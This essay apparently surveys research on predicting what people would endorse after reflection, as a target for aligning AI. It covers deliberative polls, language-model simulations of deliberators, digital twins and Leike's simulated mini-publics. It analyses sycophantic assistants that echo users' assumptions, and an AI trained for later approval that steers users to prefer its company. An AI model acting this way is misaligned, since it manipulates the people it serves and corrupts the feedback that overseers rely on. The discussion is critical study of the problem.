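Even a model that had learned to predict what a person would want after reflection might not do so when asked. In the LessWrong post *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposed building an AI from a very good language model and instructing it to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a model trained only to predict text would continue this instruction with whatever usually follows such words on the internet.

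His example was a document headed "Notes From a Prompt Factory". If you found this online today, it would be fiction, because there are no prompt factories. A model that predicts text well will therefore write fiction, and a better model will do so more reliably. Blueprints of a working fusion power plant would also be fiction today. Proofs that there are infinitely many primes are different, because many people have written correct ones. Another commenter added that the answers we would want from an aligned superintelligence are the kind that people fabricate today.

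Suppose a letter begins, "I am Fred, and I have now studied moral philosophy for ten years." Fred hasn't, so someone must have made the letter up. A model's best prediction of the rest is therefore what a present-day author would imagine a wiser Fred writing. Hubinger and colleagues describe the general problem. A developer can tell the model that certain words appeared, but not that the events they describe really happened.

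Trott answered that language models absorb the knowledge of millions of authors, and that a better learning algorithm would do this better. Wentworth agreed that models have this knowledge but argued that they use it to predict the fabrication. So the two arguments are compatible, and a model could have learned how Fred would really change without that knowledge appearing in the letter.

To draw out more of what a model knows, Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking each training document with its real date and source, or training on documents in the order people wrote them, so that the model always has to predict a real future. Training on diaries this way would teach a model how people's views change from one year to the next. But most diaries record ordinary years rather than anything like *I*. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that the model would usually have to predict only a short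 time beyond what it has seen.

In *All of Oleg Trott's Comments + Replies*, Trott suggests labelling a small part of the training text as true or false, so that developers can later ask for true text. This might work for chemistry, but nobody knows which label to give a letter from Fred's future self.

Wentworth's argument concerned models that only predict text. Post-training can reward proofs only when they are correct, but a reader who found a fabricated letter from Fred moving could still give it full marks.

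### What ratings record

Ratings give developers something that ordinary text doesn't, which is a person's reaction to a particular answer on a question of the developer's choosing. In the usual method, a rater sees two answers, *a* and *b*, and picks one. A *reward model* then learns a score, *r*, for each answer so as to fit the choices:

*P*(rater prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

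This equation has no term for what the rater would think later. Suppose Fred has quarrelled with his brother and tells an assistant that he will never speak to him again. Answer *a* supports his decision, and answer *b* asks whether he has considered apologizing. Of 100 people in Fred's position, 70 prefer *a* at the time, so the reward model learns to score *a* 0.85 higher than *b*. Six months later, 60 of the same people would prefer *b*, and a reward model trained on those later preferences would score *a* 0.41 lower than *b*. If nobody asks them again, training pushes the assistant toward *a*.

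The problem here is when the developer asked. Collecting ratings after six months would be slow and expensive, but it would record approval at that point and so provide real ground truth for a modest *I*. Hiring someone to judge what Fred would think after ten years is less useful. The rater hasn't seen that Fred either, so the rating measures whether the answer sounds like something a wiser Fred would say.

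Later ratings still depend on how developers collect them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can shift even with the order of the questions. Raters also share the assumptions of their time, and Qiu and colleagues worry that models trained on raters' preferences will preserve moral blind spots.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a bias in which some people learn more from feedback that confirms what they think than from feedback that contradicts it. Someone with this bias can make exactly the same choices as an unbiased person whose options gave different rewards, so watching for longer wouldn't tell the two apart. A researcher would have to intervene, for instance by giving people good evidence against their view and seeing what they do with it.

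An assistant trained for approval tends to repeat a user's assumptions back to them because users like it, so the user sees less evidence that they might be wrong. If the assistant agrees with Fred about his brother for six months, Fred may still prefer answer *a* afterward. His second rating would match his first, and a developer could easily mistake that for a settled view.

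## Tests against people who actually deliberated

Researchers can learn what people think after reflecting by having them reflect and then asking them. A well-established way to do this is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they repeat the survey. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx explain in *DeliberationBench* (2026) that the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

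The second survey records a value of *R*(*p*, *q*, *I*) that a real person reached. The procedure *I* is also quite specific, since the organizers chose the briefing papers, the timetable and the rules of discussion. On one online platform, for example, groups usually have 5 to 12 people, each speaker gets up to 45 seconds per turn, and the group votes on when to move to the next topic. Such surveys give researchers ground truth about reflection that ordinary text and ratings rarely contain.

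A poll provides only partial ground truth because it covers a few days of reflection on a few questions. Fred's hatred of Steve won't fade in that time, and organizers are unlikely to choose it as a topic. The result also depends on the procedure. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who choose what goes into the briefing can't do so from a neutral standpoint, so a different briefing might lead the same people to different conclusions. In CEV's terms, participants get some of "knew more" and a little of "had grown up farther together", but hardly any of "were more the people we wished we were".

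Still, if a system can't predict what people will think after a few days of discussion, we have little reason to trust its predictions about what they would think after fifty years of growing up. It could conceivably do better over the longer period, because further reflection sometimes reduces spread, but someone would have to show that it does.

### How people change places

Reports on deliberative polls often focus on averages, which can hide most individual changes of opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 participants support a proposal and 40 oppose it. If 20 people on each side switch during the discussion, the result is still 60 to 40. A model that predicts no change would get the total right but be wrong about 40 people.

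In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) call this reshuffling *opinion mixing*. They measured it in two online polls run with the technology company Meta. In the first, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed safety and governance in virtual worlds, while a control group of 6,101 answered both surveys without briefing or discussion. People answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10.

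For every pair of people, Goyal and colleagues checked whether the one with the higher answer in the first survey also had the higher answer in the second. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

*τ* = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

If everyone moves up by two points, *τ* is 1, because their order hasn't changed. If the second answers are unrelated to the first, *τ* is about 0. *τ* is therefore independent of the average, which can stay the same even when people change rank.

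| Poll | Median *τ*, deliberators | Median *τ*, control group | Pairs that swapped, deliberators | Pairs that swapped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, virtual worlds | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| 2023, AI chatbots | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

The percentages are calculated from *τ*, with ties between people who gave the same answer broken at random. Deliberators changed places more than the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so the effect is consistent across questions in both years.

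It is also small compared with the reshuffling in the control group, where about a third of those pairs swapped although nobody had briefed the participants or organized a discussion. Some of these people may have thought about the questions on their own, but others probably just used the scale loosely. A model can therefore fail to predict someone's second answer without having misjudged how they reflect. Researchers need a control group to tell how much of the change came from deliberation.

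### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, a public committee in South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It surveyed the panel before giving out information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the second, and 59.2% in the third.

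Those steady figures leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. So at least 32% of the panel must have changed their answer, even if nobody switched sides.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) repeated the poll with language models as simulated participants. It used 498 records of real respondents from the first survey, selected to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. Each simulated participant received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and chose between resuming and halting. It then read a short summary of each side's arguments and chose again. Finally, the simulated participants held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The study followed this procedure with six models.

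They also ran a solo version, in which each simulated participant made its statements without seeing anyone else's. In another version, they told the simulated participants which side their real counterparts had taken in the first survey.

| Support for resuming (%) | At the start | After the summaries | After discussion | After the solo version | After discussion, told the real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
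| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The six models' initial support for construction ranged from 29% to 89%. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of them, by up to 28 points, while the real panel's support rose slightly after its information stage. By the end of the discussion, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel concluded.

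A forecaster using only the first survey and assuming no change would have predicted 57.0%, missing the final result by 2.2 points. The closest simulation missed by 10.1 points. Telling the simulated participants their counterparts' first answers reduced the smallest error to 5.4 points, but Jang and colleagues found that this was mostly because the simulations took the side they were told.

The solo version suggests that the simulated participants weren't changing their minds for the reasons people do. In every model, final support in the solo version was within 9 points of final support after discussion, so much of the movement would have happened without any discussion. Jang and colleagues then showed the simulated participants an argument against their current position and varied the label giving its source. When the argument was labeled as their own last statement, 81% to 93% switched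 sides, depending on the model. When it was labeled as another group member's, only 10% to 57% did.

Real participants seem to respond more to each other. Goyal and colleagues examined a third poll, of 617 people in 116 groups, and found that people tended to move toward the position their group had expressed, even if they hadn't spoken on the topic themselves. The briefing could have caused both the speeches and the changes of mind, so this doesn't prove that participants influenced each other. But other people are an important part of *I*, so a simulation that gives much the same results without them is probably not simulating *I*.

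All six models gave the real poll's correct outcome when asked directly, which makes the wrong majorities in their simulations more surprising. To test whether memory of the outcome had affected the results, Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name, "Garam units 1 and 2", and removed the date and some place names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away, so memory of the outcome doesn't explain the failure. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. Such a large shift after these changes also makes the simulation hard to trust on the original question.

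The simulations got some things right. When Jang and colleagues compared groups of respondents by sex, age, region or party, the models correctly identified which group was more in favor of resuming in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. When the simulated participants had an undecided option, fewer chose it after the discussion than before, as in the real panel.

The test also has serious limits. Each simulated participant was based on only five facts about a person. The summaries were a paragraph each, and three rounds of short statements are a poor substitute for three days with experts, moderators and questions. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The committee didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals and couldn't check whether any simulated participant reached the same views as its real counterpart.

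The panel's average opinion barely moved, which limits what the test can show. The poll could expose a model that predicted a change that didn't happen, but a model that repeated everyone's present opinion, without modeling reflection, would have scored almost perfectly.

### Reading about pasta

*America in One Room*, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters, is more useful here because some of its averages moved in a clear direction. Participants became slightly less hostile to people in the opposing party.

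Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models 13 facts about each participant, such as party, age and income, and asked the poll's questions before and after the model read a balanced policy briefing. (Three of the models played only 100 of the participants.) Five questions concerned the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the changes in hostility were:

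| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |

Three models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, DeepSeek V3 hardly moved, and GPT-5.1 became more hostile. Wali and Tayyab conclude that a model can give plausible opinions for a person and still change them in the wrong way. They suspect that the models rely on a stereotype of the person instead of working out how the person would respond to the information.

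They then replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both became 0.75 points less hostile to their opponents, a larger drop than deliberation produced in the real voters.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the real and simulated voters went through different versions of *I*. The real voters met and talked to people from the other party, which may be what softened their views, while the simulated voters only read. That might explain why a model changed too little, but it doesn't explain why an article about pasta had any effect.

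Simulated groups also tend to agree too easily. In a set of 20 discussion groups from *DEBATE* (2025), disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among simulated participants running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated participants who started with real people's beliefs reached full consensus far more often than the human groups, only 24% of which did. In real polls, deliberation doesn't reliably bring opinions closer together. Goyal and colleagues found that the spread of opinion increased on 39% of the questions in the 2022 poll on virtual worlds.

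### Five hundred answers about one person

Perhaps these simulations failed because the models had so little information about the people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", simulated participants that were each given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies with both the real people and their twins and compared their responses on 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

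They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

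| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748 with information about the person, only slightly above the 0.734 it scored with none. The extra answers helped the model rank people a little better. These results are for GPT-4.1, and Peng and colleagues did no better overall with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

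The models' limitations may not fully explain their weak predictions. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on the same information, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred survey answers may not contain much information about what a person will do in a new situation, in which case better predictions would require better information.

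One of the 19 studies tested whether people would change their minds. In it, 1,001 people and their twins rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote a convincing argument for the other side, and then rated their support again.

| | Average move toward the other side | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.17 points | 14.80 |
| Twins | 2.80 points | 2.43 |

The twins moved less than half as far as the people did, but the standard deviations are more revealing. The exercise affected some people much more than others, while most of the twins made a similar small concession. People with strong opinions tended to move slightly less than other people, but twins with strong opinions moved slightly more than other twins.

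People were asked to argue for or against a basic income, while the twins were asked for an argument that differed from their own position. Peng and colleagues say this difference could explain why the twins' positions shifted less. The exercise involved only a few minutes of reflection, but it followed the same individuals before and after, which wasn't possible with the Shin-Kori data.

Three of the models in Wali and Tayyab's test changed several times as much as they should have, while the twins changed too little, so no single correction to the amount of change would fix both. Nor could any such correction make a twin's change depend on the person in the way a real change does.

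### Models as discussion partners

DeliberationBench gives a more encouraging result, though it measures something else. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed a topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. The poll topics covered 65 proposals, such as taxing wealth, expanding nuclear power or letting chatbots act as romantic partners. Conversations on these topics lasted about ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

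Proposals that gained support in the conversations tended to be those that had gained support in the deliberative polls, both on American politics and on chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered.

However, the conversations with models did not reduce disagreement. In the original polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31. After the conversations with models, the standard deviation was about 0.1 higher and the gap between the parties was almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

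The models in this experiment influenced people but didn't predict anything. A good teacher may shift a class's opinions in the same direction as a long seminar would, without knowing which students will change their minds. The results are also average shifts on each proposal, and an average can be right even when the shifts for individuals are wrong.

The result still gives some reason for optimism. The models raised considerations that moved people in roughly the same direction as briefings, experts and fellow citizens had, even though Hewitt and colleagues hadn't asked them to persuade anyone or to imitate a deliberative poll. All six models had similar effects, so the result wasn't peculiar to one company's training. A model that can supply the arguments people find convincing has part of what it would need to predict where deliberation leads.

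The correlation may instead arise because briefing writers and language models both lean toward the views of educated experts and push people in that direction. It would then show that the two influences are similar, not that either leads people to what they would endorse after still more thought. Even so, a model that shared the briefing writers' outlook could more easily predict the effect of a particular deliberative poll.

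The contrast with Shin-Kori suggests that models may be better at presenting arguments than at predicting how people respond to them. Real people who talked to models changed their opinions in the direction that deliberation moves them. But when models simulated people reading arguments, support for the reactors fell in five of the six models, while it rose slightly in the real panel after its information stage. The topics and procedures differed, so this is a guess, but it fits the earlier example of Ann and Bill, who accept the same argument and draw opposite conclusions from it.

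### A test with matched pairs

The simulations are good evidence against the method of telling a model to be Fred, taking it through a discussion, and reading off what it says at the end. They are weaker evidence about what models could predict without playing the person. Strimling and colleagues instead asked models to estimate what people would say about social norms, and the models did extremely well. None of these studies had a model forecast which participants would change their minds, or compared predictions with the same individuals' answers before and after several days of deliberation.

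A better test would look for people like Ann and Bill, who agree beforehand and disagree afterward. It could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit 3,000 people at random and choose 20 questions on which a pilot group changed in both directions. They interview each person for two hours, partly about times when they changed their mind, and survey them twice, a month apart.
2. A model receives the interviews, both sets of answers, the briefing papers and the timetable. For each person and question it makes two forecasts. One is the answer the person would give in another month without deliberating, and the other is the answer they would give after deliberating.
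3. The researchers pick 2,000 people at random to deliberate for four days. The other 1,000 carry on with their lives.
4. Everyone answers the survey again.

The researchers then find pairs of deliberators who gave the same answer to a question in both earlier surveys but finished on opposite sides. For each pair, they check whether each forecast ranked the two people in the correct order. Someone who knew only the earlier answers to that question would have to guess and would be right half the time.

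The forecast without deliberation will probably do better than that, because a long interview can reveal leanings that a number on a scale doesn't. The model therefore has to make both forecasts. If each is right for 58% of pairs, the test shows only that the model infers present opinion well. If the forecast with deliberation is right for 70% instead, the model also predicts something about how these particular people respond to reasons.

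The first forecast has to accurately predict the answers of the 1,000 people who don't deliberate, or it would be too easy to beat. Their answers also show how many pairs would diverge without deliberation, as many did in Goyal and colleagues' control groups. Surveying the deliberators again after a few weeks would show how stable their final answers are, and so how close to 100% accuracy the best possible forecast could get.

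Developers should be free to choose how to produce the forecasts, whether by simulating the discussion or by asking the model directly. A close friend of each participant could make the same two forecasts, which would show whether the model predicts better than people do. The model would have to make its forecasts before the deliberation, as GPT-5.4 did before the life-story choices became public, so that it couldn't draw on the results. Because everyone answers the final survey, people who kept their views would count as much as those who changed them, unlike in written accounts.

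Some changes of view will depend on who else is in a participant's group. If giving the model the group lists makes it more accurate, the researchers can estimate how much of the variation in a person's reflective view comes from their group. If it doesn't, the model may be as insensitive to other people's influence as the simulated participants in the Shin-Kori test were.

A model that passed would only have shown that it could predict the results of four days of reflection. The researchers could follow the same people for one, five and ten years, and randomly offer some of them a long course of study and discussion. This would show whether the changes last and how quickly the forecasts get worse. It is far from certain that the changes would last, since many of the people GPT-5 persuaded in Moore and colleagues' experiment moved partway back within a single conversation. If a model is right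 for 70% of pairs after four days and 68% after five years, small errors evidently don't accumulate as fast as critics of long extrapolations fear. If its accuracy falls to 52%, there would be little reason to trust its predictions about fifty years of reflection.

Longer studies are harder to interpret, because over five years people also lose jobs, have children and follow the news. Comparing people who were offered the course with people who weren't would separate some of these influences from the effects of reflection, though many participants would drop out. The studies also couldn't reach the far end of Yudkowsky's scale, which would require participants to live for centuries or have better brains. Beyond the last survey, a developer could only extend the trend and hope it continued.

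## What follows for AI meant to act on extrapolated volition

A developer might want an AI to act on people's extrapolated volition before anyone has run studies like these. The developer could make a learned concept the AI's goal, simulate people deliberating, ask people who have really reflected, or let the AI act only on extrapolations short enough for people to check. Each design relies on a predictor of reflective endorsement in a different way, and fails differently when the predictor is wrong.

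### Making a learned concept the goal

If a learned world model contains the concept of what people would endorse on reflection, a developer could try to find it and make it the AI's goal. The obvious way to pick out a concept is to give the model labelled examples.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 descriptions of things an AI might do, and raters label each one "would endorse on reflection" or "would not". At least two of the model's concepts could explain the labels: what people would endorse on reflection, and what people now say they would endorse. Both concepts imply the same label in 950 cases, such as poisoning a river, but in the other 50, reflection would change people's minds.

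Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to reveal practices that seem harmless now but that people would later regard as crimes. One of his candidates was keeping chimpanzees in cages. If people would condemn this on reflection, a plan to build a zoo could be one of the 50 cases. Present-day raters would label it "would endorse", because that is what they sincerely expect.

| Concept | Labels it fits among the 950 | Labels it fits among the 50 | Total |
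|---|---|---|---|
| What people would endorse on reflection | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| What people now say they would endorse | 950 | 50 | 100% |

Training strongly favors the wrong concept because it fits the labels better. If the model assigns a 1% chance to any label being a mistake, each disputed case multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong concept by 99, and 50 such cases multiply them by about 10^100. Collecting 10,000 labels from the same raters would only add more disputed cases.

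The raters weren't careless, so asking them to be more careful wouldn't help. Labels from people who had deliberated would help, but only if they covered more than half of the 50 disputed cases. If they covered 20, the right concept would fit 970 cases and the wrong one 980.

The resulting AI would look excellent in ordinary tests, but its goal would concern what people say, which a powerful AI can change.

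A good reply to this argument is that labels select one concept without erasing the other, so a developer might still reach the right one by other means. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task that the model could do much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on the correct answers, while human annotators reached 60%.

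A method like this wouldn't copy the raters' mistake about the zoo, but it finds whatever concept stands out most to the model. It failed when the researchers decided that the better poems were those containing the word "sun", because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggests that rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that data may contain features that people can't detect and that stand out to a model more than truth does. What people now say they would endorse appears all over the training text, so it may well stand out more than reflective endorsement. The researchers knew their method was 80% accurate because they had the correct answers. A developer would have no such answers for the 50 disputed cases, and so couldn't tell whether the method had found the right concept.

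Another approach is to train the model on cases that are easy to verify and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. For reflective endorsement, the easy cases are ones like Fred's boxes, where the person agrees as soon as they learn the facts. A well-informed rater also gets these cases right, so they fit both reflective endorsement and the rater's judgment, and training on them doesn't favor either.

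Arbital recommends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. No rater knows or understands as much as the extrapolated people in CEV would, so raters' labels are a poor way to identify this target.

### Simulating the deliberation

A developer who doesn't want to rely on finding the right concept could specify *I* and simulate people going through it. Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) describes a practical way to start. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published it on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with the subtitle "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models".

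Leike was interested in questions on which reasonable people disagree even when they have the same information, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. Companies mostly decide these questions by themselves. He would prefer to ask a *mini-public*, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question and deliberate about it. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and developers may have millions of questions. He proposed a cheap approximation in four steps:

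1. Developers collect questions that involve values, starting with difficult chatbot conversations.
2. They hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views. They read a neutral briefing written by an AI, question an AI assistant, talk to each other and explain their decisions. The developers record everything.
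3. They train a language model on the recordings, so that when it receives a person's background it imitates how that person deliberates.
4. For a new question, they run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let the copies deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT that would let users dispute an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. He didn't want simulations to replace people in important decisions.

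Step 1 needs no ground truth because it only chooses the questions. Step 2 creates ground truth, as a deliberative poll does. For step 3, developers can hold back some recordings and check whether the model reaches the same conclusions. Leike discusses three ways to measure success. Ordinary prediction error mostly reflects how people phrase things, so he doesn't find it very informative. Participants could rate how well the model represents them. Comparing the decisions of simulated mini-publics with those of real ones is closest to what he cares about, but it is also the most expensive.

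Step 4 has no ground truth for a new question unless the developer pays for a real mini-public, which is the expense the simulation was meant to avoid. No experiment could reveal the correct way to combine the participants' conclusions, either. Leike's candidates include discussion until the group finds a compromise, ranked voting, and quadratic voting, which gives people more influence on the questions they care about most. The same discussion could lead to different decisions under each method.

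He recommends continually checking a sample of simulations against real people. Suppose a developer uses simulations to decide a million questions, and 10% of the decisions are wrong. If the developer runs real mini-publics on 20 randomly chosen questions, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 agree with the simulations. The developer would therefore probably discover a problem, but would not know which of the other decisions to reverse.

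Leike points out that these checks work only when the simulated backgrounds belong to people who could take part. He also sees an advantage in simulating perspectives that no available participant has, even those of people who don't exist. So developers could not check the simulation in some of the cases where it would be most useful.

Leike would also rerun simulations with different participants to see whether the decision changes. This would expose results that depend on who takes part, but not a bias that all the simulated participants share. In the Shin-Kori test, all six models ended with a majority on the opposite side from the real panel. Nobody had trained those models on recorded deliberations, so the test doesn't refute Leike's proposal, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among simulations as evidence that they are right.

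Even if all four steps worked, the result would fall well short of CEV. Leike calls the proposal a concrete step toward CEV, but says its purpose is to represent people's current values. CEV would require the simulated people to keep developing. Under his proposal, developers would instead wait for real people to change their minds and then repeat step 2. He accepts that this limits moral progress to human speed.

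In the long run, he would like to make the simulated participants smarter without changing their values, which he considers an important challenge because education and critical thinking tend to change people's values. For extrapolated volition, some of those changes are the reason for running the simulation. The developer would have to keep the changes the real person would make and prevent the others, but recordings of a short deliberation contain little evidence about which are which.

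### Asking people after they have reflected

A more cautious developer could have people reflect on the questions that matter and record their conclusions. The predictor would then only have to apply those conclusions to similar cases.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a small system of this kind with GPT-3.5. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully. The agent moved around a grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and collected apples and garbage.

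Each participant first explained their verdicts on a few examples. The model guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered. Participants whose views had changed could revise their earlier verdicts, and seven did. The model then asked about the example it was least certain about. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

Afterward, participants labelled 50 scenarios, and the model used the conversation to predict their labels on 20 of these. Blair and colleagues compared it with a version that received verdicts and explanations but didn't engage the participant in reflection. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each person's labels. In a second study, nine people followed the same procedure with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should harm.

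| Method | Examples from each person | Accuracy, respectful behavior | Accuracy, self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| A separate network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the language model's accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second result is much less certain because it comes from nine people, and the margin of error runs from 4 to 27 points. The networks did far better than the dialogue in the second study, though they needed five times as many examples. People also agreed with one another more about the car than about respect, so pooling their labels worked better for the car.

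The participants reflected before they labelled the scenarios, so their labels are ground truth for an *I* that consists of a 16-minute dialogue. But Blair and colleagues didn't collect labels on the same scenarios before the dialogue, so the study can't show how many verdicts changed because of it. The model may have done better mainly because it learned more about views that participants already held. Blair and colleagues report that the method helped even when participants' opinions stayed fixed.

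Some participants changed their definition of respect, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider it. Helping people reconsider is part of the system's purpose, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If the model suggests that a respectful agent would pick up garbage before taking apples, and the participant adopts this idea, the model will then predict the participant's labels better, partly because it supplied the standard they are using. This matters little in an imaginary orchard, but an assistant that talks to someone every day for years could also supply the standards they apply to their politics or their marriage.

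### When the AI shapes the later preference

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address this problem directly. They represent a person's preferences at time *t* as θ*ₜ*, which changes partly in response to the AI. Let τ be everything that happens up to some later time *T*. Kanwal and Tran define *D*(τ; θ*_T*) as the person's dissatisfaction when they look back on τ with the preferences they have by then. It is high if they would have preferred a different course of events that was readily available. Reflective endorsement requires

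*D*(τ; θ*_T*) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers are willing to tolerate.

This definition specifies when the person judges but not what they do before then. Someone could reach time *T* without learning anything or thinking about the question, so the definition measures later approval rather than approval after a specified *I*. But it lets the developer get ground truth by waiting until *T* and asking the person.

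The danger is that the AI influences θ*_T*. An assistant that helps people plan their evenings might encourage them to see their friends, and 80 out of 100 would be glad a year later. If it instead gradually persuaded them that they would rather spend their evenings talking to it, 95 would be glad. An AI that aims only for later approval would choose the second policy. Philosophers worry that a procedure could brainwash people and leave them grateful for it, and training an AI for later approval would reward that outcome.

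*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that many current training methods already pursue objectives that can lead an AI to influence users' preferences in undesirable ways. One strict remedy would allow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that followed the rule would probably often do nothing.

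Their own answer is to limit how far the AI may move people. They compare its policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ*ₜ* under π, average θ*ₜ* under π₀)

Here *d* measures the distance between preferences. Kanwal and Tran limit both the size of Δ at each moment and its total over time. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, what a human tutor would do. The assistant that led people to prefer its company to anyone else's would soon exceed a reasonable limit.

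They also require that the AI not increase, on average, the factual errors behind a person's preferences, so it couldn't win people over by falsely telling them that their friends dislike them. When it is unsure what a person wants, it should favor policies that keep the person's options open.

These constraints would rule out some crude manipulation, but the formula for influence misses some cases because it compares averages. Suppose Fred's opinion on some question would be 50 out of 100 under the baseline, and the AI is equally likely to push it to 20 or to 80. His average opinion is still 50, so Δ is 0. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would detect this influence.

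Choosing and measuring the baseline is harder. A developer who gives Fred an assistant can't observe what he would have wanted without it. A randomly chosen control group can show how the assistant changes people on average, but not how it has changed Fred. So this design also requires predicting what Fred would have wanted, but the prediction is easier than the one CEV requires because it only supposes that he went on with his ordinary life.

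A limit on influence also treats good and bad influence alike. Helping Fred forgive his brother could count as much toward the limit as turning him against a friend. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for people whose existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, since protecting those preferences may do harm. They leave open the choice of baseline, distance measure and limits, which they say depends partly on value judgments.

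### Giving more weight to "no"

An AI that acted only on short extrapolations could work with a less accurate predictor. Yudkowsky thinks people should observe a similar limit when helping a friend. They shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for other people's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that decision.

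Yudkowsky thought that a very powerful AI needed different precautions. If Fred makes a wish that would kill him and angrily orders the AI to stop arguing, granting the wish would be little better than shooting him. So the AI should pay some attention to distant volitions, at least when they are opposed to something.

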